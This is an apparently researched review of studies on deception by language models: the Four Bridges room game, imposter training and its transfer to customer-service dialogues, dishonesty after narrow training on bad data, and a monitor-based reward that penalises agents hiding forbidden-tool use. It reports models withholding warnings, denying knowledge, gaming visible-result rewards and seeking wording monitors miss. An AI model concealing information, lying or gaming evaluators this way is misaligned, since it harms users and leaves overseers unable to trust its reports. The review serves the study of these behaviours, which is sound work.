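*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that assigns nobody a deceptive role. Four players must each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food and one is the "death room". One player, the informed agent, learns from a private message which room that is, and the others don't know that anyone was told. The players have 35 seconds to talk, then another 35 seconds to commit to a room.

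A player alone in a food room scores 2 points, two players in the same food room score 1 point each, and three or more score nothing. Anyone in the death room loses 1 point.

The rules reward secrecy slightly. If the informed agent says nothing and everyone takes a different room, it scores 2, two others score 2 and the fourth loses 1. If it warns everyone and they all avoid the death room, they do best when two players share a room and the other two have one each. The group's total rises from 5 to 6, but the informed agent averages only 1.5 if everyone is equally likely to share. It can still score 2 honestly by warning the others and claiming a food room for itself.

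Casey and colleagues tested eight recent models from four developers, each of which played 49 games as the informed agent. They classified 73% of the games as deceptive. The rate was 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, and 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, which named the death room outright in 78% of its games.

These rates depend on a broad definition of deception, which includes staying silent. Grok 4.6 mostly withheld the information or went along with a plan that put somebody in the death room. Claude Opus 5 went further and proposed the death room to another player in 90% of its games. Only one of the 392 games fell into the category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge, so the rates would have been close to zero if the definition had required a false statement.

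The rules don't require the informed agent to lie, but they also don't make clear that it may share what it knows. The prompt tells the agent to maximise its score and labels its information as private, which some models seem to have read as an order to keep it secret. In one game, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote in its private notes that revealing what it knew "could be risky/against rules". Claude Opus 5 showed less concern with the rules in its notes from another game, writing that whoever took a certain room would die, "but that's not my problem". Adding a sentence to the prompt that permits the agent to share its information would help show whether models withhold it out of obedience or out of indifference to the other players.

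The large differences between models suggest that the game alone did not produce the behaviour, since all eight had the same rules and the same mix of opponents. Deception also brought little advantage, as the informed agent had a food room to itself in 91% of all games, with little difference between honest and deceptive play. The models must differ either in how they understood the rules or in how willing they were to let another player lose.

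In one variation, Casey and colleagues told everyone that one player knew which room was the death room, without saying who. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5, but stayed high for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. False statements, however, rose from one game to 42, and in 39 of those the informed agent denied knowing anything when asked. The researchers suspect that direct questions caused much of the change. Many of the models apparently let others walk into danger if nobody asked, but would not lie when questioned.

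Adding one sentence took GPT-5.6 Sol from nearly always deceptive to never deceptive, so a rate measured in one version of a game is a poor estimate of how often a model would deceive people in general.

In another variation, the informed agent was told that the death room would permanently eliminate anyone who entered it. Only Claude Opus 5's rate changed much, falling from 100% to 76%. This could mean that the other models didn't care about the consequences, or that they knew it was a game in which nobody could really die.

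The best evidence for a link with behaviour outside the game comes from attempts to make a model more honest. The researchers applied two methods developed on other material to Qwen3.6-27B. One strengthens a pattern of network activity associated with honesty, and the other trains the model to keep giving honest answers when its input is deliberately disturbed. Deception fell from 86% of games to 0% with the strongest version of the first method and to 6% with the second. Both methods had previously reduced deception by imposters in Among Us.

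The honest versions also did worse for themselves, getting a food room to themselves in 27% and 37% of games, compared with 80% for the unmodified model. The faster opponents could use a warning to claim a safe room first. Honesty learned outside the game carried over well, which suggests that deception in games is not entirely separate from deception elsewhere. But the methods may just make a model volunteer whatever it knows, and that would make it share more in a game whether or not it had been trying to deceive anyone.

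### From games to assistant work

No study seems to have trained a model only as an imposter and then measured its honesty on ordinary tasks. The closest is a study by He and colleagues, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three hidden-role games and then tested it on AI-LieDar, a collection of dialogues in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. In one, a customer asks about a product with a faulty zipper. Another model, GPT-6-Luna, played the human and judged the answers.

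| Stage of training | Truthful | Concealed or equivocated | Stated a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitating winning games | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

The model stated falsehoods in these dialogues half as often at the end of its training on the games as at the beginning. During reinforcement learning, however, concealment and vagueness replaced the false statements, and truthful answers did not become more common. False statements fell by about 16 percentage points during this stage, a drop too large to be chance. The changes in truthful answers are not statistically significant, but with 290 dialogues, a real decline of five points could easily go undetected.

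A similar shift occurred inside the games. When the model played an imposter, it accused a player it knew was innocent in 22% of its speeches after imitation, 34% after 180 updates and 40% after 240. Over the same stages, its statements of known falsehoods fell from 13% to 8% and then 7%. These falsehood figures exclude one game whose rules made them hard to compare. He and colleagues conclude that the model came to prefer accusations that nobody can disprove from the game's record, and that this preference carried over to the dialogues.

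This is plausible, but accusing an innocent player and hiding a fault from a customer are different acts. The model also became quieter, which could explain part of the shift more simply. After reinforcement learning, it did nothing on about 4% of its turns in the dialogues, up from 0.1%, and a model that says less will make fewer false claims and leave more out. Such turns are probably too rare to explain the whole change.

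The result also can't show how playing the imposter affects a model, because this model trained on both sides. Playing crew might have made it more honest while playing the imposter made it less so. The study had no comparison model with the same amount of training on games that give nobody a reason to mislead, so we can't tell whether hidden roles had anything to do with the change.

Anyone who measured only false statements, as the probes built for these games do, would have seen a large improvement in honesty.

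### Dishonesty from unrelated training

Narrow training can change a model's honesty in situations that look nothing like the training examples. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained open models on insecure code, incorrect maths or bad medical advice. They then tested whether the models would contradict their own beliefs, using the MASK benchmark, which compares a model's answer to a plain question with what it says under pressure to answer differently.

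In one part of MASK, Llama-3.1-8B's honesty score was 34 after training on incorrect maths and 57 after training on correct maths. The scores were 38 after incorrect medical advice and 55 after correct medical advice. In another part, training on insecure code lowered the score from 71 to 37, but training on incorrect maths raised it.

The results were also mixed on DeceptionBench, a test for answers that contradict the model's own reasoning. The model deceived in 34% of cases after training on severely incorrect medical advice and in 22% after training on correct advice. After training on the most insecure code, the rate was 27%, the same as before any of this training.

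Small amounts of bad data sometimes made models less honest. When bad medical examples made up 1% of an otherwise normal training set, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by about a quarter from its original level, and Llama's fell by 8%. But on DeceptionBench, Llama deceived less often after training with 5% bad examples (21%) than with none (26%). In another experiment, an assistant trained on its conversations with simulated users became less honest when only 10% of those users held biased views.

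Hu and colleagues give a reason to test whether models trained as imposters also deceive outside the game, but they don't predict the result. A model trained on bad medical advice may learn to be a careless or harmful assistant in general because nothing excuses the advice, whereas a werewolf's role explains its lies, which might keep a model from learning to lie elsewhere. The role-play objection also applies to the test. Smith and colleagues illustrate it with an example from the part of MASK that produced the maths and medical results above, so some of the fall in honesty could be a greater willingness to play along with a scenario.

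### When the rater sees only part of the work

Lying works for an imposter because the players who judge it haven't seen everything it did. The same incentive to lie exists outside hidden-role games. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a reward based on the visible result of their work. In a question-answering task, the models could use a forbidden tool to get the correct answers. In a role-playing task, they played professionals with an improper motive or a hidden mistake, and a user asked them about it.

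The researchers then continued training with a monitor, a second model that reads the full record of the agent's work. The table shows how behaviour changed.

| Model | Behaviour | Before training | Rewarded for the visible result | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Used the forbidden tool | 0.2% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| | Deceived in role-play | 88% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Used the forbidden tool | 0.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
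| | Deceived in role-play | 81% | 77% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Used the forbidden tool | 0.1% | 100% | 0.0% |
| | Deceived in role-play | 69% | 31% | 7% |

Li and colleagues say that rewarding models for visible success drove deception to nearly 100% in all their tasks, but their figures support this only for the task with a forbidden tool. In role-play, deception was already common before training, and it fell for two of the three models. The training reliably taught models to use the forbidden tool, but using it is not deceptive in itself, and the models passed off its results as an ordinary web search in only 5% to 15% of cases.

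The monitor changes what pays. It accuses the agent of a particular deception and quotes the evidence, and another model checks whether the evidence supports the accusation. The agent's reward becomes

$$R-\lambda V,$$

where $R$ is the reward for the visible result, $V$ is the strength of the confirmed accusation, from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. Suppose that cheating always earns $R=1$, honest work earns 0.4 on average, and $\lambda=1.5$. If the monitor catches cheating with probability $p$ and always makes a full-strength case, cheating earns $1-1.5p$ on average. It stops paying once $p$ exceeds 40%.

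The monitor has to keep learning because the agent will search for wording that the monitor misses. When Li and colleagues used a fixed monitor that gave only a verdict, the rate of deception in role-play stayed between 80% and 87%. With the learning monitor, the models also got better at answering questions without the forbidden tool, succeeding honestly on 38% to 47% of them, up from 16% to 33% before any training.

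These results suggest that a model can learn to mislead its evaluators without playing Werewolf, if the evaluation has a similar blind spot. In that sense, hidden-role games are a useful model of a wider problem. But the experiment doesn't show that habits learned in one setting carry over to another, because the researchers tested the agents on the kinds of task used in training. It also doesn't show whether the agents would stay honest after the monitor was gone.

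### What the researchers fear

*Multi-agent KTO* compares deception in Werewolf to bluffing in poker and calls it "fundamentally different from real-world deception". Yet it also says that the ability to deceive must stay confined to games, and it restricts the trained model to research use. The difference it describes is that the players have agreed to the deception. The paper does not test whether a network would deceive only where people have agreed to it.

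Zhang and colleagues focus on the skill of social influence, which they call a "dual-use capability" because a model that can bring a team to agreement could also steer people's choices or exploit their biases. They propose that a reward for influence should depend on whether the model understands the situation, whether its message has the intended effect, and whether that effect serves an appropriate goal. Rewarding the effect alone could produce a persuasive model with bad aims. They suggest that in real use, such rewards may also need limits that protect truthfulness, consent and people's freedom to decide.

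The evidence is mixed on whether imposters learn a general skill. The imposters trained by He and colleagues became much better at beating a familiar opponent but no better at beating a new one. Some other trained imposters improved against new opponents too. If a model's lies work only on one opponent, the model is less dangerous outside the game than one would guess from its win rate.

Sarkar and colleagues worry that the crew's tendency to invent evidence could be dangerous outside the game. The comparison with poker is weaker for the crew, because an imposter needs to mislead people to win, while a crew member could win by reporting what it saw. Its false statements resemble those of an assistant that makes up a source to support a conclusion it thinks is right. That habit could do harm even if the model never tried to lead anyone to a false conclusion.

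These positions are more compatible than they seem. Bluffing in a game can be harmless even if the skill it teaches could be misused, and the crew can pick up bad habits even if the imposters don't, so each claim needs to be tested separately.

### An experiment that could decide

One could train separate copies of a single language model, some playing only imposters and others only crew. A control group would play a cooperative game of similar length in which nobody gains by misleading anyone. All copies would receive the same number of updates and be rewarded only for winning. Each group would need several copies, because training runs can turn out very differently.

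The researchers would then give every copy tasks unrelated to games, such as reporting on a job in which one step failed or answering a customer's question about a faulty product. Some tasks would give the model a reason to mislead and others would not. With a complete record of each task, the researchers could count false statements, omissions and voluntary admissions separately. If 25% of the control group's answers were misleading, about 330 answers from each group would usually be enough to detect a rise to 35%, though more would be needed if copies within a group varied a lot. In a further set of tasks, the researchers would openly ask the model to mislead somebody, to measure its skill at doing so.

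If *Multi-agent KTO* is right that deception in games stays separate from deception elsewhere, the copies trained as imposters should be as honest as the control group in their ordinary work. If they are equally honest but better at misleading people when asked to, the concern about dual use would be justified, even though training had not made them more inclined to deceive. If the copies trained as crew invent evidence in their reports more often than the control group, Sarkar and colleagues would have reason to worry about habits learned on the honest side.

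The same experiment could test the role-play objection. A second group of imposters would train under identical rules, but their instructions would describe an office where one employee is leaking documents and the others vote on whom to dismiss, without mentioning a game. If only this group became dishonest in ordinary work, then the game framing would have kept the first group's dishonesty from spreading.
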